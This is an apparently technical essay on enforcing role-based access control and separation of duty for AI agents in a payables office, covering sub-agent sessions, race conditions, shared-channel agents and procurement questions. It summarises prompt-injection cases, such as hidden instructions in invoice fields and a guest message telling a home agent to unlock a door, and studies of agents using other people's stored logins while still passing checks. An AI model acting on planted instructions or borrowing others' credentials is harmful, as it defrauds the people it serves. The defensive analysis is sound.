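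Scheduled jobs are easy to forget when a role changes, because they aren't running at the time. Anthropic's *New in Claude Managed Agents* mentions that Rakuten has agents produce weekly or monthly reports. Suppose Dana schedules a monthly payment job while she is a Payment Approver and changes roles two weeks later. If the job calls CreateSession with her name each time it starts, the system checks her current roles and refuses to create the session. If the job uses a credential saved on the day she created it, it will probably keep making payments. OpenAI's scheduled automations can either create a new session each time or continue an existing conversation, and this choice also affects the agent's context.

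### Checking again during use

Shorter sessions reduce these delays. Another remedy is to check the user's roles again while a session is open. Surapani and colleagues argue for deciding on each tool call separately, instead of relying on a broad credential that the agent received at the start. CheckAccess already runs on every request, so the standard needs only one more condition:

result = true if some r ∈ session_roles(s) has ((operation, object), r) ∈ PA and (session_users(s), r) ∈ UA

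The added condition requires the session's owner to still hold the role or, in a system with a role hierarchy, to be in authorized_users(r). With this condition, the agent's attempt to enter the last invoice on Tuesday fails even in the long session.

A product could also test the DSD formula on every call. It could then accept a new constraint immediately and refuse requests from any session that violates it until that session drops a role. One long run would no longer delay the constraint for other sessions.

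Ganie (2025), in *Securing AI Agents*, proposes a similar design for industrial systems. A central component looks up the user's role for each request, so role changes apply immediately in ongoing sessions. However, the mathematical model gives every user exactly one role, so no user can hold two conflicting roles. An office could use the same lookup but would still need to add the separation rules.

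Checking each call is not enough when one call takes a long time. If the agent releases 300 payments with a single request, CheckAccess runs once, before the first payment. Under Jaehong Park and Ravi Sandhu's usage control model, from the early 2000s, a system can decide whether to allow an access before it begins, keep checking while it continues, and withdraw it if a condition stops being true. The payment system could look up Dana's role before each payment and stop at number 120 if she had just lost that role.

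Continuous access evaluation applies the idea to tokens. The service that issues them notifies other services of events such as a disabled account, and those services then refuse the affected tokens even if they have not expired. Microsoft uses this method in its identity platform. An office that relies on it should check whether losing a role also triggers a notification, because a system that reacts only to disabled accounts would have let Dana's agent continue.

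Anthropic's vaults fall in between. The platform looks up credentials again from time to time, so replacing or deleting one takes effect in running sessions without a restart. The documentation does not give the interval, which matters a great deal for an agent. If an agent releases one payment every two seconds and the system refreshes its roles every five minutes, up to 150 payments could go out after the administrator removes the role, compared with perhaps ten from a person clicking through approvals.

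Checking every call takes little computing time. If the agent makes 1,000 calls and each lookup takes ten milliseconds, the checks add ten seconds to a 50-hour run. Availability is a bigger problem, because when the role database is down, the system must either stop the agent or act on roles that may be out of date. If the agent stops after 120 of 300 payments, someone has to confirm that those 120 went out and decide who may release the other 180.

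The office can look up roles before every payment and every change to a supplier's bank details, and refuse the action if the lookup fails. For reading invoices, a lookup from a few minutes earlier is usually recent enough.

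## Counting active roles when an agent starts subtasks

Looking up roles on every call does not help if the system counts them in the wrong place. An agent can start a sub-agent that works alongside it, so roles may be active in several places at once. Dynamic separation of duty (DSD) counts the roles active in one session, so the result depends on how the office gives the sub-agent access.

Suppose Dana again holds Invoice Clerk and Payment Approver, and the Enter and Pay constraint (n = 2) keeps the two from being active together. Her agent has Invoice Clerk active and is processing invoices. It starts a sub-agent to release the payments that are due.

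### Three ways to give a sub-agent access

If the sub-agent shares the parent's session, it has to add Payment Approver to the session's only active role set, {Invoice Clerk}. The count would be two, so the system refuses. The standard's formula works here unchanged, but the parent and sub-agent always have the same permissions, so a sub-agent that only has to read a supplier's website could also enter invoices. If the sub-agent switched the session to Payment Approver, the parent would lose Invoice Clerk, perhaps halfway through an invoice.

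**A new session under the same user.** The software that starts the sub-agent calls CreateSession(Dana, {Payment Approver}, s2) while the parent's session, s1, is still open. The short form of the DSD formula by Li and colleagues gives:

s1: |{Invoice Clerk} ∩ {Invoice Clerk, Payment Approver}| = 1 < 2

s2: |{Payment Approver} ∩ {Invoice Clerk, Payment Approver}| = 1 < 2

Both sessions pass the check, as they did when Dana opened two windows. She had to open the second window on purpose, but an agent may start a second session only because its developer found that subtasks finish sooner when they run in parallel.

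A stricter dynamic constraint would not help if every sub-agent activates one role in its own session, because each session then has only one active role and n is always at least two. Only the static constraint (SSD) still sets a limit. With n = 3 for the four payables roles, Dana holds at most two of them, so her sub-agents can activate at most two between them.

If the sub-agent is a **separate user**, it has its own entry in USERS, its own assignment to Payment Approver and its own session. That session also has only one role from the set, so it passes the dynamic check. Counting roles across all of Dana's sessions would also miss the conflict, because this session isn't hers. The office should create such users in advance, because an agent that could call AddUser and AssignUser as needed could hand out whatever roles it liked.

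### Counting across sessions

The repair is to combine the active roles of all the user's live sessions before counting. A session is live from CreateSession until DeleteSession. The rule becomes:

|(⋃ session_roles(s)) ∩ rs| < n, for every user u, taken over every live session s with session_users(s) = u

When the sub-agent has its own session under Dana's name, the union is {Invoice Clerk, Payment Approver}. The count is two, so the system blocks s2. A role that is active in several sessions counts once, so Dana can still run ten sub-agents that all enter invoices.

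The user-based form of DSD that Ahn and Sandhu defined in 1999 is this rule with n = 2. In their notation, OE picks any one element of a set, U is the set of users, and CR is a collection of sets of conflicting roles. Their two forms are:

User-based: |roles\*(sessions(OE(U))) ∩ OE(CR)| ≤ 1

Session-based: |roles\*(OE(sessions(OE(U)))) ∩ OE(CR)| ≤ 1

The only difference is the extra OE in the session-based form, which picks out a single session before the count. (The asterisk means that inherited roles count too.)

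The office could also count by task. Let task(s) be the originating task of session s, meaning the request from a person that led to the session, either directly or through other agents:

|(⋃ session_roles(s)) ∩ rs| < n, for every task k, taken over every live session s with task(s) = k

The standard has no function that maps a session to its task, so the software that starts sub-agents has to copy the task's identifier from the parent's session to each sub-agent's session. The agent should not supply the identifier, because it could then declare a new task to activate a conflicting role.

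The table shows what each count finds when the parent has Invoice Clerk active and the sub-agent asks for Payment Approver.

| Sub-agent's access | Count by session | Count by user | Count by task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shares the parent's session | 2, refused | 2, refused | 2, refused |
| Own session, same user | 1, passes | 2, refused | 2, refused |
| Separate user | 1, passes | 1, passes | 2, refused |

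With either of the wider counts, CreateSession and AddActiveRole must test the union of the active role sets instead of a single set. CreateDsdSet and the other functions that tighten a constraint must do the same, or the system could accept a constraint that open sessions already violate.

### Where each count goes wrong

Counting by task looks best in the table, but both wider counts make mistakes.

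Suppose Dana has one agent enter this week's cleaning invoices while another releases payments for invoices that Priya entered last week. The two jobs are unrelated, and Dana isn't approving her own work. Counting by user gives two active roles, so the system blocks the second job. Counting by task gives one active role for each job and correctly allows both.

Suppose Dana wants to pay her shell company. She starts one task that enters its $4,800 invoice and, while that is still running, another that releases all payments due. Each task has one active role, so counting roles by task would allow the theft, while counting them by user gives two active roles and prevents it.

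Counting active roles by task can also block work that two people have properly divided. In a month-end task, one sub-agent might enter invoices in Priya's session while another releases payments in Dana's. Two people are responsible, as separation of duty requires, but the system blocks the work because both roles are active in the same task.

A better choice for the payables office is to count by controlling person, as it already does for assigned roles. With agents(p) again standing for the agents that person p controls, the rule is:

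|(⋃ session_roles(s)) ∩ rs| < n, for every person p, taken over every live session s whose owner is p or belongs to agents(p)

This rule catches both the sub-agent with its own user entry and the pair of simultaneous tasks. It allows Priya and Dana to share the month-end work if each controls her own sub-agent. A sub-agent normally belongs to whoever controls its parent, because the parent writes its instructions. Each sub-agent therefore has to be added to the register of agents as it starts, before it activates a role.

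The rule still prevents Dana's two unrelated jobs from running at the same time, so one has to wait. For payments, that delay is probably worth accepting. Like the standard's own count, the rule can't stop Dana from running the two fraudulent tasks one after the other.

### Two activations at the same moment

Even the right count can fail if two role activation requests arrive together. A person using two windows is unlikely to activate two roles within a few milliseconds, but an agent that starts five sub-agents at once may do so routinely.

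Suppose Dana's sessions s1 and s2 are both open with no active roles, and the system counts active roles by user. The parent agent requests Invoice Clerk in s1 at the same moment that the sub-agent requests Payment Approver in s2.

| Time after 09:00:00 | Request in s1 | Request in s2 | Dana's active roles |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 ms | Reads Dana's active roles: none | | ∅ |
| 2 ms | | Reads Dana's active roles: none | ∅ |
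| 3 ms | Count would be 1, so it passes | | ∅ |
| 4 ms | | Count would be 1, so it passes | ∅ |
| 5 ms | Adds Invoice Clerk | | {Invoice Clerk} |
| 6 ms | | Adds Payment Approver | {Invoice Clerk, Payment Approver} |

The system calculated both counts correctly from the data it had read, but the s2 data was out of date by the time it acted. This is a time-of-check to time-of-use fault. Because the system doesn't check the roles again after activation, the violation lasts until one of the sessions drops its role.

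To prevent this, the system must make the check and the update one indivisible step. A lock can do this by letting only one request at a time read and change Dana's active roles. The request in s1 takes the lock at 1 ms, passes the check, adds Invoice Clerk and releases the lock at 4 ms. The request in s2 waits until then, reads {Invoice Clerk}, and fails because the count would be two.

The lock must cover everything counted. Locking each session separately would change nothing in the table, because the requests concern different sessions. If the office counts by controlling person, the lock must cover that person and all their agents. If the access control system runs on several servers, they must share the lock, or two servers could each approve one of the requests.

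The standard's own count of active roles needs the same protection when sub-agents share a session, because two of them can request conflicting roles at once. ANSI defines AddActiveRole as a condition and an update, as if calls arrived one at a time, and leaves the programmer to handle overlapping calls. Ahn and Sandhu's language describes one snapshot of the system at a time, so it can express the rule but not how overlapping calls break it.

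Agents can block each other for much longer than the milliseconds a lock lasts. Suppose the parent keeps Invoice Clerk active while it waits for the sub-agent's result. The sub-agent can't activate Payment Approver until the parent deactivates Invoice Clerk, and the parent won't continue until the sub-agent finishes, so neither makes progress. The software that starts sub-agents can avoid this by first deactivating the parent's conflicting role.

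Crashes cause a similar problem. If a sub-agent stops without anyone calling DeleteSession, its role stays in the count and blocks the others. The office can give each session a short lifetime that the software renews while the sub-agent is working. When the lifetime expires, the system must delete the session rather than just leave it out of the count, because a sub-agent that was merely slow could otherwise keep using an uncounted role.

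### Constraints tied to a piece of work

Chadwick and colleagues dealt with constraints across sessions in 2007. One of their examples is a bank teller who becomes an auditor before the annual audit and could then audit their own cash handling. As with Dana's role swap, neither of the standard's checks would prevent this.

Their solution, multi-session separation of duties, applies a constraint within a "business context", such as an audit period or one tax refund, however many sessions the work takes. They write a constraint on roles as:

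MMER({r₁, …, rₙ}, m, BC)

Under a multi-session mutually exclusive roles (MMER) constraint, nobody may activate m or more of the n listed roles within the business context BC. (Here m corresponds to the standard's n.) For the bank, the constraint is MMER({Teller, Auditor}, 2, "Branch=\*, Period=!"). The asterisk means that all branches count together, and the exclamation mark means that each audit period counts separately.

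The payables office could treat each invoice as a context:

MMER({Invoice Clerk, Payment Approver}, 2, "Invoice=!")

The system keeps a history of the requests it has granted, with the user, active roles, operation, object, context and time of each. Suppose Dana's agent enters invoice 4471 as Invoice Clerk, and her sub-agent then asks to release the payment as Payment Approver, in another session but under her name. After the ordinary access check, the system does the following:

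1. It counts the roles in the request that belong to the constraint. There is one, Payment Approver.
2. It counts the other roles from the constraint that Dana has already used on invoice 4471. There is one, Invoice Clerk.
3. It allows the request only if the second number is less than m minus the first. Since 1 is not less than 2 − 1, it refuses.

If Priya had entered the invoice, the second number would be zero and the system would allow the payment. The rule therefore allows Dana's two unrelated jobs, which the system would refuse if it counted by user or by controlling person. Unlike a count of active roles, the rule applies whether or not Invoice Clerk is still active, so Dana can't get around it by dropping one role before she activates the other.

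The paper also has a version that lists permissions instead of roles. It can prevent a clerk from both preparing and issuing the same refund cheque, which DSD could not do. Listing the same permission twice prevents a manager from approving one cheque twice.

Chadwick and colleagues acknowledge that this design requires the system to receive the same user identifier in every session. A sub-agent with its own entry in USERS would therefore start with an empty history. They suggest linking a person's different identifiers to one local identity, and an office using the design for agents could link each agent to its controller in the same way.

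The application also has to attach the business context to every request. The payment system should fill in the invoice number, because an agent could name the wrong invoice.

The published algorithm also has two gaps. It reads the history and later stores the new record, with no lock in between, so two simultaneous requests can both pass. It also skips the test for the first request in a context, so a session with both roles active could get one request through. The office should therefore keep its ordinary DSD constraint too.

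The authors built the design into PERMIS, their existing access control system. They expected that version to scale badly because it had to rebuild the history from its audit logs every time it started, and they planned to move the history to a database.

### Session state outside the agent

*Bounded Agents* (Muruaga, August 2026) applies a similar idea directly to agents. It describes a gateway between the agents and their tools that records what has happened in each session. A session begins when a person starts a task and includes every sub-agent that works on it, so the design resembles counting by task.

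The gateway holds the record, and the agents can't reset or forge it, even if an attacker has taken one of them over.

Muruaga counts types of action instead of roles. An administrator lists pairs that must not occur in the same session, such as reading confidential data and sending something outside the company. Once any agent in the session has done one, the gateway refuses the other. The paper proves that no permitted sequence of actions can then produce a forbidden outcome, under three conditions:

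- The list contains at least one necessary pair of actions for every forbidden outcome.
- The gateway handles the checks of concurrent sub-agents one at a time.
- The list stays the same throughout the session.

Requiring checks to be handled one at a time rules out the timing fault. The proof assumes this requirement, but Muruaga did not measure how much it slows responses when requests compete. In single-threaded tests on an otherwise idle laptop, a complete authorization check took 0.05 milliseconds at the median and 0.24 at the 99th percentile. At the median speed, a queue of 100 requests would take about five milliseconds, not counting network delays or the time needed to manage the queue.

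With the full list, the gateway blocked every attack in 544 test cases of attempted data theft. When Muruaga removed a single pair from the list, 39.9% of the attacks succeeded.

Muruaga also wrote 24 attack variants aimed at forbidden outcomes, and the gateway blocked 23. The remaining one read the data in one session and sent it in another. Dana's two simultaneous tasks exploit the same weakness, which Muruaga lists as a known limitation.

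For the payables office, the pair would be entering an invoice and releasing a payment. The rule would be stricter than DSD within a task, because the agent's actions would still count after it dropped the role. An agent that entered one invoice on Monday could not release any payment later in the same session, even for an invoice that Priya had entered.

The design also lets the gateway lift the restriction on a forbidden pair of actions if the person who starts the session explicitly authorizes both when declaring its purpose. This exception makes sense when the threat is an outsider who has manipulated the agent, but it would undermine separation of duty because Dana could declare that her task is to enter and pay invoices. The office would have to switch the exception off for this pair.

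## Keeping sessions apart when an agent serves several people

All these counts depend on knowing who owns each session. The ANSI standard gives each session a single owner, and the functions that change its roles or delete it work only if the user named in the call is that owner. No function transfers a session to another user or adds a second owner.

CheckAccess is less strict because it doesn't take the requester's name as an input. This rarely mattered when the person at the keyboard was the session's owner. But if Dana left her screen unlocked, Omar could use her permissions, and CheckAccess would return the same results as it would for Dana.

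An agent in a shared channel has the same weakness as the unlocked screen. Dana, Omar and Priya all give it instructions in one conversation, but each session the agent uses can have only one owner. Keeping sessions apart is even harder with a shared inbox, because suppliers write to it too and a sender's address is easy to forge.

Traditional identity systems assume long-lived human accounts, whereas agents act for many users at once, according to the Coalition for Secure AI's *Agentic Identity and Access Control* (2026). Anthropic's *Agent identity in Claude Tag* raises the same problem for a version of Claude that works in Slack channels, arguing that when several people are directing it, no one person's permissions would be right every time.

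### A session for each requester

Suppose Dana is an Invoice Clerk and Omar is a Payment Approver, and neither holds the other's role. The Enter and Pay constraint still applies. At 10:00 Dana asks the agent to enter a $4,800 invoice from a new cleaning company and tells it she has checked the supplier. At 11:00 Omar asks the agent to approve pending payments. The agent goes through the queue, finds nothing wrong with the cleaning invoice, and pays it.

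The office could have the software around the agent open a session for whoever makes each request:

CreateSession(Dana, {Invoice Clerk}, s1)

CreateSession(Omar, {Payment Approver}, s2)

Each session has one owner and one role from the constraint, so DSD allows both sessions. Counting roles by user or by task gives the same result, because two people made separate requests. If Dana had asked for the approval herself, CreateSession would have failed, since she isn't a Payment Approver.

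The rule is satisfied, but the same agent handled both steps. It read the invoice for Dana and accepted it as genuine, then decided an hour later whether to pay it. Omar contributed one sentence, which didn't mention the invoice. The system separated his authority from Dana's, but unless he looked at the queue himself, nobody judged the invoice independently of the agent. A forged invoice that deceives the agent at 10:00 will probably deceive it again at 11:00.

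The log makes this worse because it records that Dana entered the invoice and Omar released the payment, just as it would if they had done the work by hand. An auditor reading it would conclude that the duties had been separated.

The office can fix this by recording which agent performed each step and applying Chadwick and colleagues' history rule to agents as well as people. If the agent entered invoice 4471, the payment system would block it from releasing that payment in anyone's session. Omar would have to approve the invoice himself or use a separate agent.

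This design is already in use. According to Alation's *Security and permissions*, each person who uses the company's Slack assistant connects with their own access token instead of a shared bot account, although an administrator can configure a shared service account as a fallback for database queries. According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Workspace Agents for Enterprise and Business*, each connected app can use either the account of the person running the agent or an account the agent owns. In Slack, though, OpenAI's agents generally use shared or builder-configured connections, because Slack can't pause a run while someone signs in (OpenAI's *Workspace agents security overview*). Connecting accounts in advance, as Alation's users do, seems to avoid this problem.

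### One session for everybody

Alternatively, the agent can be a user with its own roles and work for everyone in one session. Suppose it holds both Invoice Clerk and Payment Approver, and at 10:00 it has Invoice Clerk active. At 11:00 it tries to add Payment Approver, and the system refuses. The agent then drops Invoice Clerk and tries again, this time successfully.

DSD has required the agent to make two extra calls. It can be a bigger problem for colleagues, because they all share one active role set. If the agent is halfway through an invoice for Priya when Omar asks it to handle payments, either her invoice or his payments must wait.

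The switch does not enforce any separation, because CheckAccess checks only the agent's roles. Dana could have sent the 11:00 message herself, and the agent would still have released the payment. The log would list the agent for both steps, so an investigator would have to search the channel to find out who had asked for them.

This is the confused deputy problem, which Norm Hardy described in 1988 using the example of a compiler. The compiler could write to a system directory because it kept usage statistics there, and the same directory held the billing file. A user who had no access to that file named it as the place for the compiler's debugging output, and the compiler overwrote it. The compiler had permission to write there, and the user had permission to run the compiler, so each check passed. The fault was that the compiler used its own authority to write to a file the user had chosen.

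In the channel, Dana chooses an action that the agent carries out under the authority it holds. Surapani and colleagues argue that a system should therefore check whose authority it is exercising and for what task, as well as which credential it is using.

Anthropic chose an agent-owned identity for Claude Tag in channels so that, with no personal credentials involved, a shared channel can't become a way into someone's private data. The agent can also run scheduled tasks when nobody is asking. But Anthropic's *Security and data* states that, by default, anyone in a connected Slack workspace can invoke Claude in channels, although an Owner can narrow this. If an administrator gave the agent's service account the right to release payments, everyone who could invoke the agent would in effect have that right too.

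An office that uses this design should give the agent only the permissions that everyone who can invoke it already has. In the payables channel, the agent might then be able to view invoices but not enter or pay them.

### A joint check on every call

A stricter version keeps the agent's own session but, like the Microsoft system, limits each tool call to what both the agent and the requester may do. CheckAccess then needs the requester, q, as an extra argument:

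result = true if some r ∈ session_roles(s) has ((operation, object), r) ∈ PA, and some r′ with (q, r′) ∈ UA has ((operation, object), r′) ∈ PA

The agent must have the permission through an active role, and the requester through an assigned role. Salesforce applies a similar rule when people connect their own accounts to Slack. The app's scopes or the user's own permissions apply, whichever are more restrictive.

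Dana's invoice and Omar's approval both succeed once the agent has switched roles. If Dana sends the 11:00 message, the call fails because none of her roles can release payments. The log can name both the agent and the requester, as in "the agent, for Omar". The software must take the requester's name from the authenticated chat account. If the agent supplied the name, an email beginning "Omar would like you to" might be enough to make the agent act with his authority.

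DSD still counts only the agent's active roles. A requester who holds both roles could have the agent enter an invoice, switch roles and pay it, and every call would pass the joint check. The same agent also judges the invoice twice, as it does with separate sessions.

| Design | What DSD allows | What it separates | What the log shows | What the office gives up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A session for each requester | Both steps, in different sessions | Dana's and Omar's authority | Dana entered, Omar released | Work that has no requester or needs several people's data |
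| One session for everybody | Both steps, after a role switch | Nothing | The agent did both | Any limit based on who is asking |
| The agent's session with a joint check | Both steps, after a role switch | Dana's and Omar's authority | The agent did both, for Dana and then for Omar | The same work as separate sessions, plus the effort of maintaining two sets of permissions |

For payments, the joint check is probably the best of the three designs because its log records what happened. It still needs the history rule, because none of the three separates the agent's judgement at 10:00 from its judgement at 11:00.

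### What Dana's request leaves behind

Closing a session, like changing roles, doesn't clear the agent's context or stored memory. At 11:00 the agent may still have Dana's remark that she checked the supplier. That remark could lead it to pay, although Dana has no authority over payments. The joint check can't detect this, because Omar did ask for the approval. The agent would be using Omar's authority for Dana's purpose, so this is also a confused deputy problem.

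One user's instructions can lead the agent to misread another user's request, even when both users are honest. Suppose Dana tells the agent to include disputed invoices when she asks for a list of "pending" items. An hour later, Omar asks it to approve pending payments, and it applies Dana's definition and pays the disputed invoices.

*No Attacker Needed* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested harmless requests of this kind. In one example, a user explains that "last year" means the past 12 months. The agent stores this and later gives a wrong answer to another user who meant the calendar year. An earlier user's request changed the result in 57% to 71% of runs, depending on the dataset. The tests used GPT-4o, a model from 2024, and follow-up tasks chosen because they related to the earlier request, so the rates are not an estimate for a current agent in ordinary use.

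Having a language model strip out user-specific conventions before the system stored anything cut the rate from 57% to 6% for shared Slack conversations. The rate fell only from 71% to 33% on one set of hospital records, where the memory also held reusable program code.

Newer models make related mistakes with logins. In *Whose Credential Is It?*, Liu and colleagues (2026) gave agents a shared memory containing 763 logins from 99 simulated users. For 84.7% of the apps that a task required, the memory search returned somebody else's login. The agents rarely used these logins under ordinary conditions. But when the researchers replaced the requester's own login with another person's and did not label its owner, all seven models used it, in 28 to 33 of 35 runs each. In 29 runs across three models, the agent used another person's account and still passed the benchmark's success test, so an office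 that checks only whether the work got done could miss that the agent used the wrong account.

Naming the owner in the stored note cut misuse from 92 of 305 paired runs to 1. But when notes wrongly named the requester as the owner, two models used the other person's login in 13 to 32 of 35 runs, depending on the model and the wording.

Labels seem to work less well for preferences. In *Learning from Others, Acting for You* (2026), the system labelled each preference with its source and told the agent to treat other users' preferences only as weak hints, but agents still sometimes followed another user's preference over the current user's. A password clearly belongs to one person, but a colleague's preference can look like useful advice. Dana's definition of "pending" is closer to a preference than to a password.

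*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* attributes part of the problem to training, since most models learn from conversations with one user and don't learn to track who may see what. It cites privacy leaks of roughly 40% when agents summarised meetings between several parties, even with explicit privacy instructions. An office should therefore not rely on an instruction such as "ignore what Dana said when you work for Omar".

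### Isolation between requesters

A more reliable approach is to keep Dana's material out of Omar's context altogether. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (2026) compares this to how an operating system gives each running program its own memory. The agents it examined ran successive tool calls in one shared context, and none had a deliberate isolation policy. Anthropic's *Agent identity* describes a separate working environment for each Slack thread, but that would not keep Dana's material out of Omar's context if both write in the same thread.

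In *Taming Various Privilege Escalation in LLM-Based Agent Systems*, Ji, Wu and colleagues (2026) describe SEAgent, a framework that isolates users. They first showed the need for isolation with a smart-home agent that served an owner and a guest. The owner asked the agent to read the guest's messages, which contained an instruction to open the front door. When the owner's request and the guest's messages shared one context, the attack remained practical even against a model trained to resist such instructions.

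For each user u, SEAgent keeps a separate state:

S_u = (C_u, T_u, R_u, G_u, M_u)

These are the user's context, the actions the agent has requested, the responses, a graph of where information has flowed, and stored memory. When Omar writes at 11:00, SEAgent builds the context only from his history, so it doesn't include Dana's remark or her definition of "pending".

Within each user's state, SEAgent applies mandatory access control, meaning rules that the agent can't change:

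1. An administrator labels each tool by what it acts on, what it does, how sensitive it is, and whether its output is private or trustworthy. Other agents and databases get labels too.
2. As the agent works, SEAgent adds each tool call and message to the graph.
3. Before a tool runs, SEAgent compares the graph with its policies. One policy blocks a sensitive action if unverified content from outside led to it.
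4. SEAgent denies the call, asks the user or allows it. If no policy matches, it allows the call.
5. After the request, SEAgent clears the context and the graph. If a later request needs something from that user's history, SEAgent restores the item along with its links in the graph.

The published tests mostly cover hidden instructions in content the agent reads. On the AgentDojo benchmark, these attacks succeeded 39.14% of the time against an unprotected agent, 0.82% against an earlier isolation system called IsolateGPT, and never against SEAgent. On another benchmark, instructions planted in a database succeeded 50% to 80% of the time against the unprotected agent, depending on the type of harm, and never against SEAgent.

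SEAgent moderately reduced the agent's performance. It wrongly blocked about 5% of harmless tasks that needed three or more tools, and none of the simpler ones. With SEAgent's memory component on, the agent got 68% of tool calls right overall, compared with 73% when unprotected, but on tasks with two tools, accuracy fell from 74% to 50%. The policy checks took less than 0.01 seconds on average.

Ji and colleagues tested SEAgent's confused deputy defence on a single case. A search agent from an unverified source asked a trusted agent to unlock the front door, and SEAgent blocked the call because the request had started with the unverified agent. The attack resembles Dana borrowing the channel agent's authority, but SEAgent's policy depends on how far the administrator trusts each agent, not on what each person may do, so an office would still need the joint check.

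The paper does not test the isolation between users. It argues formally that one user's data can't affect another's, because each user's actions depend only on that user's context and memory. The argument overlooks shared records. Omar's agent has to read the ledger where Dana's agent wrote the invoice, so a hidden instruction in the invoice's description field would reach Omar's agent.

SEAgent's policies might catch that instruction, depending on the ledger's label. If the administrator labels the ledger as local, the policy on outside content doesn't apply, and SEAgent allows the payment. If the label is external and unverified, SEAgent blocks every payment after the agent reads the ledger. The office could change the policy so that SEAgent prompts Omar for approval instead, which would also make him look at what he is approving. It should then remove the option to always allow the same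 pattern, because he might otherwise choose it on the first day.

Isolation also prevents a policy on either graph from detecting that one agent both entered the invoice and paid it, because Dana's graph contains the invoice entry and Omar's contains the payment. The history rule therefore needs a record outside the isolated states, and the payment system can keep that record.

### Work that needs several people's data

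Suppose Omar wants to know whether any supplier changed its bank details shortly before a large payment. Dana can read the history of the vendor file and Omar can read the bank statements, but neither can read both. A session run under either user's name lacks half the data, and the joint check refuses half the calls no matter who asks. A single session owned by the agent could answer the question in seconds, but it could also reveal each user's records to the other.

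*Multi-User Large Language Model Agents* (2026) gives each person a private context and everyone a shared one. The agent sees the shared context and whatever each person submits, then decides what to write in the shared context. This relies heavily on the agent's judgment, which is a concern given how often agents leaked information from meetings.

The office can divide the task instead. An agent in Dana's session extracts the supplier numbers and the dates of the changes, and Dana agrees to release that list. A second agent, in Omar's session, compares the list with the bank statements. Omar gets his answer without seeing the rest of the vendor file.

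The agent's answer also needs protection, because everyone in the channel can see a reply posted there. Alation warns that other people can see its assistant's responses in public mode. *Multiplayer Tool Calling*, from the workplace chat product Mattermost, sets separate rules for who may approve a tool call, whose credentials it uses and what others in the channel see. The payables agent could send Omar the result privately, or post only what every member of the channel may read.

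Dividing the task takes longer, and someone has to decide in advance which fields may pass between sessions. If Dana is on holiday, Omar's question waits until she returns or the office names a deputy.

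## Choosing a system that can enforce both checks

All the arrangements described so far need a product that refuses a conflicting role both when an administrator assigns it and when a session activates it. A product can conform to ANSI INCITS 359 without doing either.

### What conformance covers

Clause 2 of ANSI's 2004 text requires a conforming system to implement all of core RBAC, as specified in clause 6.1. Role hierarchies, static separation of duty (SSD) and dynamic separation of duty (DSD) are optional. A supplier can omit hierarchies or offer them in limited or general form, and can include or omit SSD and DSD independently. Ignoring the optional review functions, that gives 3 × 2 × 2 = 12 possible combinations, called packages in Annex A.5, and only three of them include both SSD and DSD. A buyer therefore can't tell from conformance alone whether a product separates duties.

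ANSI does not interpret its own standards, so a buyer can't ask it to settle a disagreement about the wording. It refers such requests to the standard's secretariat. A buyer that wants dynamic separation of duty (DSD) to count roles across all of a user's sessions should write that into the contract.

A compliance document is also worth asking for. An archived NIST page lists one for Enterprise Dynamic Access Control, a US Navy project that builds on INCITS 359. A supplier that has worked through clause 6 should be able to produce a similar one.

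### Questions for the supplier

| Function | Question | Why the answer matters |
|---|---|---|
| SsdRoleSets, DsdRoleSets | Can the product list its current constraints? | Each separation component must include this, so a product that can't do it lacks the component |
| CreateSsdSet | Can n be higher than 2, and what happens if existing assignments break the new rule? | Some products allow only pairs, and the standard rejects the rule |
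| AssignUser | Does the count include inherited roles and the roles of agents the user controls? | The standard requires the first in a system with a hierarchy, but the second is an addition |
| CreateSession, AddActiveRole | Do both test DSD, and over which sessions? | The standard's test covers one session at a time |
| CheckAccess | Does it use inherited permissions, and does it confirm that the owner still holds the role? | A senior role may get around DSD, and a removed role may keep working |
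| DeassignUser | What happens to open sessions? | The standard allows three answers |
| DeleteInheritance | Does a senior role keep what it inherited through a deleted link? | Annex A.2.1 allows either answer |
| GrantPermission | Does the product warn when a role gains a permission from a conflicting duty? | The standard has no such test |
| SessionRoles, UserPermissions | Does the product include them? | Both are optional |

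The question about DeleteInheritance is easy to overlook. Suppose Payables Manager inherits from Invoice Lead, which inherits from Invoice Clerk, and the administrator deletes the link between Payables Manager and Invoice Lead. In some products, Payables Manager still inherits from Invoice Clerk, so Ruth can keep entering invoices.

If an office already has conflicts, logging them may work better than refusing to create the new rule, as the standard's CreateSsdSet does. According to Microsoft's documentation for its business software Dynamics 365, an administrator first adds a separation rule, then runs a command that checks existing roles against it. The system logs a conflict if a user's assignments or a role's definition breaks a rule, and the administrator has to resolve it. Checking role definitions should also catch the case in which Vendor Editor gained permission to enter invoices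 and release payments. However, a logged conflict continues until somebody resolves it.

### Central systems without sessions

Many companies manage roles in a central identity system, such as Evolveum's midPoint, and people do their work in other systems. Dana would become an Invoice Clerk in three steps:

1. The administrator assigns her the role in the central system.
2. The central system creates an account for her in the ledger and adds it to the ledger's group for invoice clerks.
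3. Dana logs in to the ledger, which checks her group on each request.

The central system controls the first step, so it can enforce SSD there. Evolveum's *Segregation of Duties* describes pairs of roles that nobody can hold at the same time. Alternatively, midPoint can respond to the conflict with another action, such as an extra approval.

DSD has to be checked in the third step, which doesn't involve the central system. That system never receives a CreateSession or AddActiveRole call, so it can't refuse one that would violate DSD.

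Li and colleagues proposed making sessions optional because a standard that excluded such products, including SAM Jupiter and IBM Tivoli, seemed unnecessarily narrow. They considered these products among the most important applications of RBAC, since lower administrative costs were one of the strongest reasons for adopting it.

Ferraiolo, Kuhn and Sandhu answered in *RBAC Standard Rationale* with the example of Role Control Center, a central system that NIST developed. It has no sessions of its own, but requires every system it manages to have accounts, groups and sessions. When a user logs in to one of those systems, the local session includes the groups that Role Control Center gave the user, and the paper counts the corresponding roles as active. It describes the product as meeting the requirements for core RBAC, general hierarchies and SSD, but does not mention DSD.

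The local session contains every group the user received through Role Control Center, so this arrangement doesn't help much with least privilege, which is one of the stated reasons for requiring sessions.

An agent that logs in to such a ledger as Dana would have both of her roles active from its first call. Opening a new session for each task step would not help, because every session would have the same roles active. To enforce DSD, the office would need a ledger that lets a session activate only some of a user's roles, or a gateway between the agent and the ledger.

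A gateway is the better choice if the conflict spans two systems. Suppose Invoice Clerk is a group in the ledger and Payment Approver is a group in the bank's payment portal. Each system records only one role, so both could enforce DSD perfectly and still fail to detect the conflict. One gateway in front of both could detect it. The central system could also prevent it with SSD, if the office is willing to stop Dana from holding both roles.

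### Systems that allow one active role

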